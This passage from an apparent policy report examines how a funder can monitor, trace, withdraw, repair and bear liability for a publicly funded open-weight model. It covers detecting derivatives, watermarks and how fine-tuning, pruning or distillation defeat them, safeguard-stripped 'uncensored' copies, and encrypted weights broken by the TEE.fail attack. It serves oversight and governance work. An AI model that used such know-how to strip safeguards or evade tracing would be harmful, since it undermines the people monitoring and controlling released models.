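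A test of the tool on 15 models and 8 possible parents, or 120 pairs, found all 13 true parents and made no false match among the other 107 pairs. That is encouraging, but the test was small. By the statistical rule of three, the rate of false matches could still be as high as 3 ÷ 107, or 2.8 per cent. At that rate, checking the 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face in July 2026 would produce about 81,000 false matches. The real rate is probably far lower, because the tool can rule out many models by their structure alone. A monitor should still confirm a match by another method before naming anyone in public.

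Checking every repository at two minutes each would take about 11 years on a single connection. A funder is looking for only one family, so it can start with models that match its own model's layer count and other dimensions.

The tool can't detect distillation, because a model trained on another model's answers contains none of that model's weights. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin may also be able to disguise the weights. The tool works only on files the monitor can obtain, so it can't check derivatives that their makers keep private.

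### Marks in the text or the weights

A developer can also add a watermark, which makes a model or its output easier to recognise. In one common design, the software that runs the model uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves, and slightly favours one half. In 200 tokens of text without a watermark, about 100 would come from the favoured half, with a typical variation of 7 either way (√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5)). A count of 140 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But someone who downloads the weights can run them with software that leaves out this step.

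Other marks are part of the weights. A developer can train a model to give an odd answer to a secret question, or add a faint pattern to the weight values. These marks are harder to remove, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites evidence that current watermarks for a model's output can become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning, merging with another model or pruning, which deletes less important weights. People make these changes for ordinary reasons, so they may destroy a mark without knowing it was there. Some marks in the weights survive more of these changes, but distillation or a combination of attacks can still defeat them.

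For now, a funder that wants a mark for tracing the model would have to ask for one. *Open Technical Problems* covers the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, and none of it mentions a tracing method. A mark could help identify a careless host that runs the model under another name, but it wouldn't identify a person who misused the model, because everyone downloads the same file.

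### Retesting popular derivatives

Nobody can test every derivative, but people mostly use a small number of models. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models, about one in 300 of those they studied, accounted for 49.6 per cent of downloads. Testing the most popular derivatives of a public model would therefore cover much of its ordinary use. It could easily miss a rare version built for crime, which can do damage with only one user, so testers should also look for derivatives with suspicious descriptions.

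Searches for models with their safeguards removed produce many false leads. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for terms associated with removing safeguards and found 17,727 candidate pages. After a language model sorted them, 30 per cent turned out to be irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original models without safeguards and 8,164 compressed copies of them.

A rise in the number of uncensored versions may have little to do with the original model. Before November 2025, people published about 89 a month across all the model families that 10a Labs studied. After a free tool reduced the work to a single command, the rate rose to about 338. If a funder's own model showed the same jump, the cause would be the tool rather than a new danger in the model.

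A funder that tested its model with refusals removed already expects uncensored versions. It needs to look for a derivative that outperforms the most dangerous copy its testers could make, because that would show the release tests underestimated the risk.

### Incident reports and agreements with hosts

A funder can't assume that the host will find dangerous derivatives. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, and the site had flagged only 16.5 per cent of them as unsuitable for some audiences.

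Hosts have better information about how a model is used because requests pass through their servers. A host could sign an agreement to report the total number of requests, the share its filters blocked and the number of accounts it closed for abuse, without sharing anyone's text. CSCS, Swisscom and Public AI could all do this for Apertus. But a permissive licence lets any other company run the model without signing anything. The funder can offer hosts incentives to sign, such as official status or early access to the next version, though criminals will prefer a host that hasn't signed.

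Public data on hosted use is limited. OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many hosts, gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures for only the ten most-used open models, so a modest national model would probably never appear in them.

The Apertus project publishes an email address for questions and removal requests. A good reporting channel would also have a deadline for replies and a promise not to sue people who test the model in good faith. *Open Technical Problems* criticises some major developers for terms that obstruct such testing. Researchers' papers usually describe faults in more detail than incident reports, but can take months to appear. Victims are the least likely to help, since someone who receives a fraudulent message rarely knows which model generated it.

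### NTIA's monitoring plan

NTIA (2024) recommended that the US government monitor the whole field of open-weight models. Officials would collect evidence about what open and closed models could do and how people used them, then compare it with a threshold for each risk. If the evidence crossed a threshold and the added risks substantially outweighed the benefits, the government might restrict access to weights or control the physical materials needed for a weapon.

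NTIA wanted officials to prepare thresholds and possible responses in advance. They would treat the abilities of closed models as an early warning, because open models tend to catch up. NTIA called the time it takes open models to catch up the "policymaking runway". By the British estimate of July 2026, that runway would be four to seven months for hacking.

NTIA acknowledged weaknesses in the plan. The government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks, and evidence for restrictions might arrive only after models with dangerous abilities existed. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* added that monitoring could be expensive for the government, burden small companies and expose business secrets.

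Only part of the first step seems to have survived. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025. CAISI has since tested some open-weight models, including DeepSeek's in September 2025 and later GLM-5.2. But there is no public sign that the government adopted the thresholds or decided what to do if a model crossed one. If CAISI reported that an open model was good at hacking, no agency was required to respond.

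### A monitoring duty for the imagined national model

A funder can copy NTIA's plan on a small scale, because it has only one model family to watch and can write the thresholds into the grant. One example is the national model imagined earlier, with illustrative figures of 70 billion parameters and $12 million for the training run.

A small team at a public testing body monitors the model after release, and none of its members helped to build or promote the model. The developer gives the team its download records and the figures from official hosts. The team publishes a summary every quarter and can warn the public without the funder's approval.

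| Counted each quarter | Finding that triggers a retest | Finding that triggers a public warning |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from the official page, Ollama and the largest repackagers | Total doubles for no known reason | None from this figure alone |
| Published derivatives, including later generations | One enters the ten most downloaded, or its page advertises help with weapons or hacking | None from this figure alone |
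| Biology and hacking scores of ten derivatives | A score more than 5 points above the worst-case copy from the release tests | Experts confirm a score above the release limit |
| Requests blocked and accounts closed by official hosts | Either rate doubles | Hosts confirm an attack that others can defend against |
| Incident reports | One credible report of serious harm | The team reproduces the fault and users can protect themselves |

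The thresholds for a retest are deliberately low. On a test with 600 questions, chance alone can produce a difference of about 5.5 points between two equally capable models that score around 40 per cent. Some retests will therefore be false alarms, which cost a little money. A false public warning would do more damage, so the team needs confirmation before it warns the public. It should also report a fault to the people who can fix it or defend against it before publishing details that would help an attacker.

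The team picks six of the ten derivatives for their popularity, two for suspicious descriptions, and two at random. The random checks are a weak safeguard. If 100 derivatives existed and five were unusually dangerous, two random picks would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Over four quarters the chance would rise to only 34 per cent. The team would have to depend more on searches and on outsiders' reports.

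Twice a year, the team also repeats the release tests on the saved worst-case copy with the newest tools and warns defenders if the score has passed the limit.

Full monitoring lasts for two years after release, followed by three years of lighter checks. If the grant ends one year after release, the duty continues for another four. The funder extends the duty a year at a time while monthly downloads remain above a tenth of their peak. The developer may have moved on to other work or closed by then, so the funder should set aside money for this work before release.

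A year of full monitoring might cost $240,000. That would pay for six person-months of staff time ($120,000), quick tests of 40 derivatives ($60,000), two rounds of repeated release tests ($50,000) and rewards for people who report faults ($10,000). Two full years and three lighter ones at $80,000 each would cost $720,000, or an estimated 6 per cent of the training cost. A country with several public models could spend less on each by having one team monitor them all.

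## Whether a released model can be withdrawn or repaired

Monitoring may reveal a fault so serious that the funder wants to withdraw the model. A company that runs its own model can withdraw it from all users at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It disabled both models for every customer worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

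Hosted access also let the government restore access to the models in stages. In late June it allowed a small group of American security firms to use Mythos 5. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them. By 1 July Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide, according to Bove (2026).

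Nobody could do any of this to weights that people have already downloaded. The day after the order, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 for anyone to run on their own hardware. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the legal site Lawfare. If Alibaba deleted Qwen, Rio would still have its model, and so would everyone who had downloaded it. A funder that finds a fault in a published model can still act, but each measure reaches only some of the people who have a copy.

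### Removing the files from hosts

The quickest step is to delete the official download page and ask other hosts to do the same. This stops people who haven't downloaded the model and don't look very hard for another copy. It also ends access through any host that agrees to switch the model off.

Microsoft researchers withdrew WizardLM-2, a family of language models, about a day after publishing it on 15 April 2024, because they had forgotten to run the toxicity test that the company required before a release. By then other people had copies, and they reposted the files on the same site, as the Apache 2.0 licence allowed. OpenRouter continued to offer the largest version. The researchers had promised to bring the model back after testing it but apparently never did, so the copies still in circulation come from the release that had not been tested for toxicity.

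Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 and deleted it from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024 without a public explanation. Programs that automatically downloaded the files from Runway's page stopped working. An unaffiliated group put up a mirror (an identical copy) on Hugging Face, and programmers only had to change the address in their programs.

LAION-5B, a dataset of nearly 6 billion links to captioned images, is the best example of a withdrawal followed by a repair. LAION, a German non-profit, took it offline in December 2023 after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse among the linked images. Child-protection groups then gave LAION lists of hashes, short codes that identify a file or link without showing what it contains. LAION removed 2,236 matching links and published a cleaned version,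 Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It urged laboratories that still had the old dataset to switch, and said they could find what to delete by comparing the two versions, but it could not make them do so. The repair also did not change models already trained on the old data, including Stable Diffusion 1.5. Thiel had recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless the models had safeguards, and Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5 eight months later.

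In all three cases the owner controlled the official page and could act without anyone's permission, but removing other people's copies depends on the host. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks. More than 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards had been on the site in July, and many remained. A funder shouldn't expect a host to search for every copy of a national model, though it could reasonably ask a few large hosts to agree in advance to act on an official warning.

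Independent copies of Apertus already exist. The Hugging Face user andreasmartin offers *apertus-v1.5-8b-text*, a text-only conversion of the smaller version whose main weights are bit-for-bit identical to the official ones. Its page includes a request that users accept the Swiss use policy, but the Swiss universities do not run that page, so it would remain if they deleted their own.

Even a funder that noticed a fault on the first day would be too late to stop copies from spreading. Ibrahim reported four million downloads of Apertus in its first year, an average of about 11,000 a day, though many were automatic. The larger version of Apertus also fits on an ordinary portable drive, so people could pass it on without using a host.

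Removing a model also hinders science, because researchers need old versions to check published results. A warning on the model's page is better than deletion if the fault is minor. For a serious fault, the funder could take the public files down and keep an archived copy that researchers can use on a supervised server.

### Ending or changing the licence

A licence influences those who obey contracts or fear a lawsuit, such as companies, hospitals and universities. How much a funder can change after publication depends on the licence it chose.

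Permissive licences allow almost any use. Apache 2.0, which covers Apertus, grants a copyright licence that is perpetual and expressly irrevocable. A user can lose the patent rights by suing over patents, but a developer that discovers a fault can't end the permission. It can publish the next version on stricter terms, but users can stay with the old version. The MIT licence, which Z.AI used for GLM-5.2, has no clause on revocation, though lawyers generally doubt that a developer could withdraw it from people who already rely on it.

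Other licences restrict use. Meta's licence for its Llama models lets the company terminate the agreement with anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the model. This gives Meta a legal claim against a known offender, but it doesn't let Meta cancel everyone's licence if the model itself turns out to be dangerous.

The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model" and reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the files contained no mechanism for doing so. A duty to update has little effect if nobody can see who is ignoring it and users prefer the version with the fault. Many stayed with version 1.5 because it was better at producing explicit images.

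Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that a developer can also build its use policy into a model by training the model to refuse prohibited requests. However, people who download the weights can remove the refusals.

A funder could reserve the right to cancel the licence for everyone after, say, a finding by an independent safety body. That would give a careful hospital a clear instruction to stop using the model. But the hospital might then hesitate to build anything on it, because a future government could abuse the clause. The hospital would also lose some of the independence from suppliers that was one of the main reasons for publishing the weights. It is also uncertain whether copyright protects weights, because a machine calculates them. If it doesn't, the licence may bind only the people who agreed to it, not those who receive a copy later.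 A narrow cancellation clause may still be worthwhile for a model that only just passed its release tests, provided everyone understands that it can't recover the copies.

### Export controls on published weights

The June order relied on export controls, which Cremean (2026) defines as federal rules on moving goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied such controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The controls worked because Anthropic still managed access to the model.

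US export law also treats published weights differently from unpublished ones. The main export regulations generally don't apply to technology that its owner has made public without restricting further distribution. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted open weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best open one, because controlling those closed models would have achieved little. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule.

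A government could change the law to cover published weights, but an order to withdraw them would still come after copies had spread. In May 2013, the State Department used export rules to make Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, take down its plans for a 3D-printed pistol. By then, people had downloaded the plans about 100,000 times in two days, and file-sharing sites kept offering them after the takedown.

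Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check each downloader's identity, which would end open access and do little about domestic misuse. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. For a publicly funded model, the best chokepoint is the decision to release it. The funder can control that decision without export law if its agreement keeps the weights on named systems until it approves publication.

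### Bans on hosting and possession

MacCarthy wants a ban on models that fail a government safety review, and has the most developed argument that such a ban could work on open weights. Most people who want a large model have to download it from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of those companies. A ban would therefore push the model into illegal circulation, where ordinary businesses would have little interest in it. Some people would disobey, but MacCarthy points out that governments ban guns and copyright infringement even though some people ignore those laws.

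A ban could affect a good deal of hosted use. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American cloud infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform to spread. A company that could no longer get a banned model through its usual host would probably switch to another model rather than buy machines to run the banned one.

MacCarthy quotes the opposing view of the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world "in minutes". If so, a US ban would stop honest American companies and researchers while criminals abroad downloaded the model anyway. The 3D-printed pistol supports Peng's view, since copying a file is much easier than smuggling a gun. Copyright is a closer comparison, and it suggests that both views are partly right. Piracy has survived decades of enforcement, yet most companies pay for their software.

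How well a ban works therefore depends on who causes the harm. A ban would largely protect ordinary users from a model that gives dangerous medical advice, because they rely on apps and hosts that obey the law. It could also stop malware like LameHug, which called a hosted model. A state hacking group would keep its own copy, and so would a criminal gang that had planned ahead. To run a trillion-parameter model, though, the gang would need several expensive processors or a cloud company that didn't check what its customers were running. A smaller model such as Apertus, which can run on a single processor once compressed, would be much easier to hide.

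Enforcement on rented machines would be harder than MacCarthy suggests. A cloud company knows which models it offers as a ready-made service, but it doesn't normally know what a customer has installed on a rented server, and finding out would mean inspecting private files. A ban limited to distribution and ready-made services would avoid most of that intrusion, but anyone able to set up the model themselves could still run it.

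MacCarthy accepts that servers outside US jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem and proposes cooperating with China, using access to the American market as leverage. Switzerland has no comparable leverage. A Swiss ban would cover CSCS and Swisscom, but an American site could choose whether to comply. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, also asks what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty. A hospital that downloaded a model to escape foreign control could keep running it after a foreign ban, but only on its own machines.

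The United States has not tried a general ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over allegations that they had copied American models. It was relying partly on procurement bans, which apply only to those who buy for the government. Lawfare also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions "on the table".

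Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act defines withdrawing an AI system as preventing it from reaching the market, and recalling one as getting it back from users or disabling it. The provider of an open-weight model can stop distributing its own copies, but has no practical way to recover or disable copies that users have already downloaded.

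A law can also make it a crime to possess a model. In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill with prison terms of up to five years for possessing or supplying AI tools designed to make sexual abuse images of children. The offence covers even copies kept off hosting platforms, although the police still have to find them. The ban is workable because nobody has a legitimate reason to own such a tool. But a general-purpose model with a dangerous fault also has thousands of honest users, such as schools, and few governments would want to prosecute them for failing to delete it.

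### Corrected versions

A funder that can't remove a faulty model can still offer a better one. A host can switch all its users to the corrected version overnight, but people who run the model themselves have to download the new file, check that it still does their job and install it. The Canton of Ticino would want to test its translations again, and the journalists at Bajour might have to adjust their search tool. Users who depend on the model for important work have good reasons to update slowly.

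A correction doesn't pass automatically to derivative models. The converted copy of Apertus will contain the old fault until its maker repeats the conversion, and so will a medical model fine-tuned from the earlier weights. The developers have added to this work themselves with Apertus Mini, a suite of 16 compact models for users with limited computing power (Anchisi and Rietz-Pankoke, 2026). If a fault had passed into all 16, the team would have to correct and test each one.

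Corrections work best when the user wants them. An office whose model invents legal citations will install a better version, but an attacker will keep the faulty one and may learn from the correction what to look for. Epoch AI's researchers started from the public fixes when they used GLM-5.3 to attack old releases of Firefox. Firefox updates itself on most computers, so the number of vulnerable copies falls quickly, but old model weights never update themselves.

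The developer should describe a fault in enough detail for users to judge whether it affects them, but leave out the exact requests that trigger it. This is easier for a bias in hiring advice than for a hidden ability to design weapons. In the weapons case, the funder should warn defenders first.

### The output filter promised for Apertus

The Apertus project planned another kind of repair, for people who want their personal data removed. The first version came out in September 2025 with a use policy, which a contributor quoted on the Open Source Initiative's forum. In the policy, the project promised a regularly updated file of hash values reflecting the deletion requests it had received. Users could apply the file as a filter on the model's output, and the project strongly advised them to download and apply it every six months.

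On the page for the larger first version of the model, Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote that no output filter was available yet and asked users to check back regularly. In July 2026, more than ten months after the first release, the Swiss AI Initiative repeated on the page for version 1.5 that it currently provided no output filter. There is no public sign that one has appeared since.

A filter of this kind would run alongside the model. The developer would hash each piece of personal data, such as a phone number, and publish only the hashes. The user's software would hash pieces of every answer and block any that matched. LAION's repair shows that matching against such lists can work, but LAION ran the check once, on its own dataset. Every hospital, company and hobbyist using Apertus would have to install the filter, keep it running and download each new list of hashes. The model could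 still produce the personal data for anyone who didn't use the filter.

Matching is also less reliable for text than for copies of a known image. A hash changes completely if one character changes, so software that looked for "12 Lake Street" would miss "Lake Street 12" unless it converted both to a standard form first. Short items can also be recovered from their hashes. Swiss mobile numbers have five main prefixes followed by seven digits, so there are 50 million possibilities. Someone with a laptop could hash all of them within minutes and find out which numbers were on the list, so the file might expose the people who had asked for privacy.

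Suppose the official hosts handled 70 per cent of all requests and applied the filter, and 10 per cent of the remaining requests were filtered too. The filter would then cover 73 per cent of requests (70 + 0.1 × 30). This would reduce the risk of someone's address appearing by chance in a stranger's answer, but it would not stop a stalker who deliberately used an unfiltered copy.

The Swiss AI Initiative described a different approach for version 1.5. It tries to handle deletion requests by updating its training data filters, promises new weights at least twice a year, and advises users to install them every six months. This is simpler for users, who get one file instead of a model and a separate filter. But the team made version 1.5 by training the existing models further, and leaving a document out of the later training doesn't remove what the model learned from it earlier. The risk may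 be small, because the team also used a training method meant to prevent the models from memorising text.

A model trained from scratch on the corrected data would be a more complete repair. The developers told the Swiss software company ti&m in an interview that they planned to release an entirely new base model towards the end of 2026. Even a retrained model would help only people who switched to it. The project can't delete anyone's data from the copies of the first version, and it would be more honest to tell people so when they send a request.

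### Technical locks and expiry dates

Users could get around an expiry date built into a released model. The simplest way to set one is with a program that checks the date and refuses to run the model after, say, two years. But the weights are only numbers that many programs can run, so a user can choose one without the check. A developer could also train the model itself to stop answering after a certain date. This works only if someone supplies the current date, and fine-tuning could remove the behaviour along with other safeguards.

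A stronger method is to distribute the weights in encrypted form. Each time a special processor loads the model, it requests the key from a server and decrypts the weights in protected memory that even the machine's owner can't read. To withdraw the model, the developer stops sending the key. Some commercial processors already support this kind of memory, but it can be attacked. In October 2025, American researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected servers. Anyone who extracted the weights even once could make an unlocked copy available to everyone.

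A locked model isn't open-weight in the sense that matters to supporters of open weights. Nobody could study its internal workings freely, and it would stop working if the key server lost its funding or a foreign government ordered it to close. Locks make more sense when downloaders are vetted, because they would make a leak harder and let the funder end access when a project finished. No existing lock lets the funder reliably recall a model that anyone may download.

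### What a funder can promise

A funder can promise to stop distributing a faulty model, warn people, offer a replacement and help them switch. It should put these promises in the grant agreement, with deadlines that start when independent testers confirm a serious fault. The deadlines below are illustrative.

| Promise | Deadline | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Take down official copies and ask other hosts to follow | 24 hours | People who have not downloaded the model, and users of cooperating hosts |
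| Send a warning by email and publish a notice | 48 hours, or later if defenders need time to prepare | Known users, and others who follow the project |
| Publish a corrected version, if a short round of training can repair the fault | 30 days | Users who install it |
| Help public bodies and makers of popular derivatives to switch | Six months | Those who find it hardest to update |

The third promise needs its condition because removing a dangerous ability could take another full training run. The funder could offer hosted access to a different model in the meantime, but promising a new model within 30 days would be reckless.

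The testing body that monitors the model should be able to order the removal of official copies on its own authority, because the developer may be embarrassed by the fault and the ministry may have just praised the model. The developer could appeal, with the files offline until the appeal ends. A mistaken removal causes some inconvenience for a few days, and the developer can reverse it. The funder should also reserve enough money for one corrected version.

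The release announcement should say plainly that the funder cannot recall the model. Hospitals, companies and police forces would then know that they may have to defend themselves against a faulty version for years after its official page is gone.

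## Who is liable when a publicly funded model causes harm

A warning or a corrected version comes too late for someone a model has already harmed. That person will want compensation, and several people and institutions are usually involved in the steps from public funding to the injury.

Suppose a university publishes the national model imagined earlier. A programmer removes its refusals, trains it further on hacking material and posts the result on a public site for free. A criminal downloads this derivative and uses it to write ransomware that locks the computers of a private clinic. For nine hours the doctors can't open a patient's brain scans, and the patient suffers a permanent disability that will cost €2 million in care and lost income.

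### From the criminal back to the funder

In a fault claim, the patient must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the damage a defective product causes even if nobody was careless. The details vary by country, but most courts would handle a fault claim in a broadly similar way.

The criminal is liable for everything, but the police may never identify them. The patient would probably sue the clinic first, because it owed its patients a duty of care and can pay. The clinic might well lose if it had ignored security updates for a year. If its security was reasonable, the patient would have to sue someone earlier in the chain of events that led to the harm.

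The programmer has a weak defence, because harm to strangers was easy to foresee from a derivative advertised as a hacking tool. Someone who had only removed the refusals, in order to write crime fiction, would have a much better defence. Either way, few programmers could pay €2 million, and this one may be anonymous.

EU law protects a host from liability for other people's files until it learns that a file is illegal, and the protection continues if it then acts quickly. A host could therefore become liable if it ignored a warning from the team that monitors the model. In the United States, a law known as Section 230 blocks many claims over material that users post, but whether this includes model weights is unsettled. A host that runs the derivative on its own servers has less excuse, because it can filter requests.

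Courts might disagree about whether the university owed any duty to a stranger harmed by someone else's use of its model. If they found a duty, the release tests would become the main evidence of whether the university had met it. The university would look careless if it had never checked how well a fine-tuned copy could hack, or had ignored a bad result, but it would be hard to fault if the model had passed demanding tests before release.

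Causation is a bigger obstacle. The patient has to show that the injury would not have happened without the university's carelessness, but the criminal could have chosen from thousands of other uncensored models. Suppose there was a 70 per cent chance that the attack would have succeeded with one of them. The chance that the release made the difference is then only 30 per cent, and a court that requires more than 50 per cent would reject the claim. The patient therefore has to prove in court the marginal risk that a funder estimates before release.

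Liability is also harder to establish when someone uses the model to commit a deliberate crime. Courts are reluctant to hold one person liable for another's intentional wrongdoing, and often treat it as breaking the chain of causation. They make exceptions when the defendant had a duty to guard against that particular crime. A university that tested its model for hacking ability because it feared attacks on hospitals would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

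The funder has the least direct connection to the harm. Paying for a project rarely creates a duty to everyone the project might affect, but if the funder approved the release, the patient could challenge that decision. The funder may also have a defence that no private company has, because many states limit when they can be sued.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, imposes strict liability on manufacturers of defective products. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected by one day. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products. EU countries must write the new rules into national law, and Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) reported in September that most were staying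 close to the directive's text.

The new directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it through a cloud service. Information is not a product, and neither is "mere source code". The text does not mention model weights. A court would probably treat a working chatbot as software, but a developer that published only the weights could argue that a file of numbers is information.

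The exclusion of free and open-source software matters more for public models. The directive does not cover such software when it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and posting it on an open repository doesn't by itself make the activity commercial. Apertus seems to fit the exclusion well, since two universities give it away under an open licence along with its code and data. A developer that publishes only the weights has a weaker claim, because the exclusion is meant for software whose source code is open too.

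Apertus could still lose the exclusion in two ways. Supplying software in exchange for personal data is commercial unless the supplier uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, so the Apertus project should use the email addresses from its registration form for little beyond security notices. The exclusion also requires a licence that lets anyone run, change and share the software freely. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum argued that part of the first version's use policy might add a restriction to the Apache licence.

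Public funding alone doesn't determine whether an institution is liable. The EU Product Liability Directive covers products supplied free of charge in a commercial activity, such as those made for a publicly financed service. It also treats anyone who has a product made, or puts their name on one, as its manufacturer. A ministry that commissioned a medical chatbot, branded it and supplied it to clinics could therefore be liable, while a university that posted the underlying weights for researchers would not.

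A company that builds on an excluded model takes on the liability. Suppose a firm uses the national model in a paid app that tells patients how much medicine to take, and a fault in the original weights causes the app to recommend a dangerous dose. Under this directive, the patient can claim from the firm but not from the university.

| Supplier | Is the supplier liable under the new directive? |
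|---|---|
| University that posts open-source weights for free, with no commercial purpose | No |
| Company that sells an app built on those weights | Yes, even for a fault in the weights |
| Company that retrains the model and sells the result | Yes, as the manufacturer of a new product |
| Hobbyist who posts a retrained copy for free | Probably not |
| Telecoms company that sells hosted access | Probably, if the hosted model counts as its product |
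| Company that publishes weights for free to attract paying customers | Probably, if weights count as software |

The last row could apply to Arcee AI if it publishes Genesis-Science-1 in Europe after the directive takes effect. A commercial manufacturer also remains liable for failing to supply safety updates it could have supplied, but not for a user's failure to install them.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as a manufacturer. Where no product safety rule defines a substantial modification, a change qualifies only if it increases or alters the risk and the original manufacturer did not foresee it in its initial risk assessment. A commercial developer that tests a copy of its model with the refusals removed has foreseen that people will remove them, so anyone who does so could argue that the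 modification was not substantial. The developer could reply that the product it supplied was not defective.

The directive makes it easier for injured people to claim. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Warnings alone don't make a defective product safe, so a notice like the one that came with the first Apertus would not protect a commercial supplier. A contract can't remove an injured person's rights.

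A crime doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability either, as long as a defect also contributed to the damage. A company whose app had a security hole is still liable when a hacker uses it. But this wouldn't help the patient in the ransomware case much. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a general-purpose model isn't obviously defective because a criminal can retrain it to write malware. The university and the programmer are probably outside the directive anyway, because both gave their models away.

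Compensation under the directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover the clinic's lost income, or invasion of privacy or discrimination that causes none of these harms. Someone whose face appears in a sexual deepfake could claim under the directive only for medically recognised psychological harm.

A platform such as Hugging Face is liable only if it lets consumers make contracts with traders, presents the product as if it or someone under its control were the supplier, and then fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month. A free download page for other people's models seems unlikely to meet these conditions.

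Patients who can't use the directive have to bring a fault claim under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make these claims easier, which would have given claimants rights to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption of causation. The Commission announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. This particularly affects people harmed by non-commercial open models, because neither directive helps them prove their claims.

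Some politicians want to try again to pass an AI liability law. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed with Jahangir the gaps left by the withdrawal of the earlier proposal and the difficulty of dividing responsibility between companies (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament is split. A Green member told colleagues that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in your house. A new law could help victims prove that a university was careless, but no rule of evidence would help them if the same attack would have happened anyway.

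### Suing the US government

The US government can be sued only where it has agreed to be. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, it accepts liability for its employees' carelessness where a private person would be liable under state law. The Act excludes contractors, so a person harmed by a publicly funded model would first have to show that a federal employee was at fault.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Orleans* (1976) shows how hard it is to hold the government liable when it only provides the money. A child was hurt in a car crash on the way home from an outing run by a local anti-poverty organisation in Ohio. The organisation got all its money from a federal agency, followed long federal rules and had once lost its funding until it appointed a new chairman, but the child still could not sue the United States. The justices unanimously held that the test is whether the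 government supervises the day-to-day work, and that funding and federal standards don't turn a grantee into a federal agency.

A funder could set a test plan, inspect the developer's systems and withhold the last payment without becoming liable for everything the developer does. Arcee AI would almost certainly remain a contractor even if the Department of Energy imposed strict conditions on Genesis-Science-1. Many scientists at the department's national laboratories are also employed by contractors, because private organisations run nearly all of the laboratories for it. Other arrangements are less clear, and LSU's *FTCA Liability* describes the distinction between a federal body and a federally funded one as often difficult and unpredictable.

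The patient can, however, challenge a federal official's own decision to approve the release, although the Act also protects "discretionary" decisions, even bad ones. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the limits of this protection in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). In 1979 a two-month-old baby, Kevan Berkovitz, took a dose of oral polio vaccine, caught polio from it and was left almost completely paralysed. His family argued that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without the required safety data, and that another had knowingly released an unsafe batch despite a policy of testing every batch and blocking any that failed.

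The Court first asked whether the official had any choice, since someone who must follow a specific rule has no discretion to protect. If there was a choice, it then asked whether the decision was the kind that involves public policy, such as how to divide a limited budget. The family won the right to continue its case because an official can't make a policy choice to break a mandatory rule. The Court compared the case with two earlier ones, about aircraft inspections and a lighthouse. All three have close equivalents in the release of a model.

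| What the agency did | Closest precedent | Does the discretionary exception protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to test only some models, and skipped this one | Spot checks of aircraft | Yes |
| Approved a release without test results that its rules required | Vaccine licence | No |
| Knowingly released a model that its rules required it to block | Vaccine batch | No |
| Received the results but misjudged whether they met the standard | Vaccine licence | Only if the judgement involved policy |
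| Set up a warning service and then neglected it | Broken lighthouse | No |

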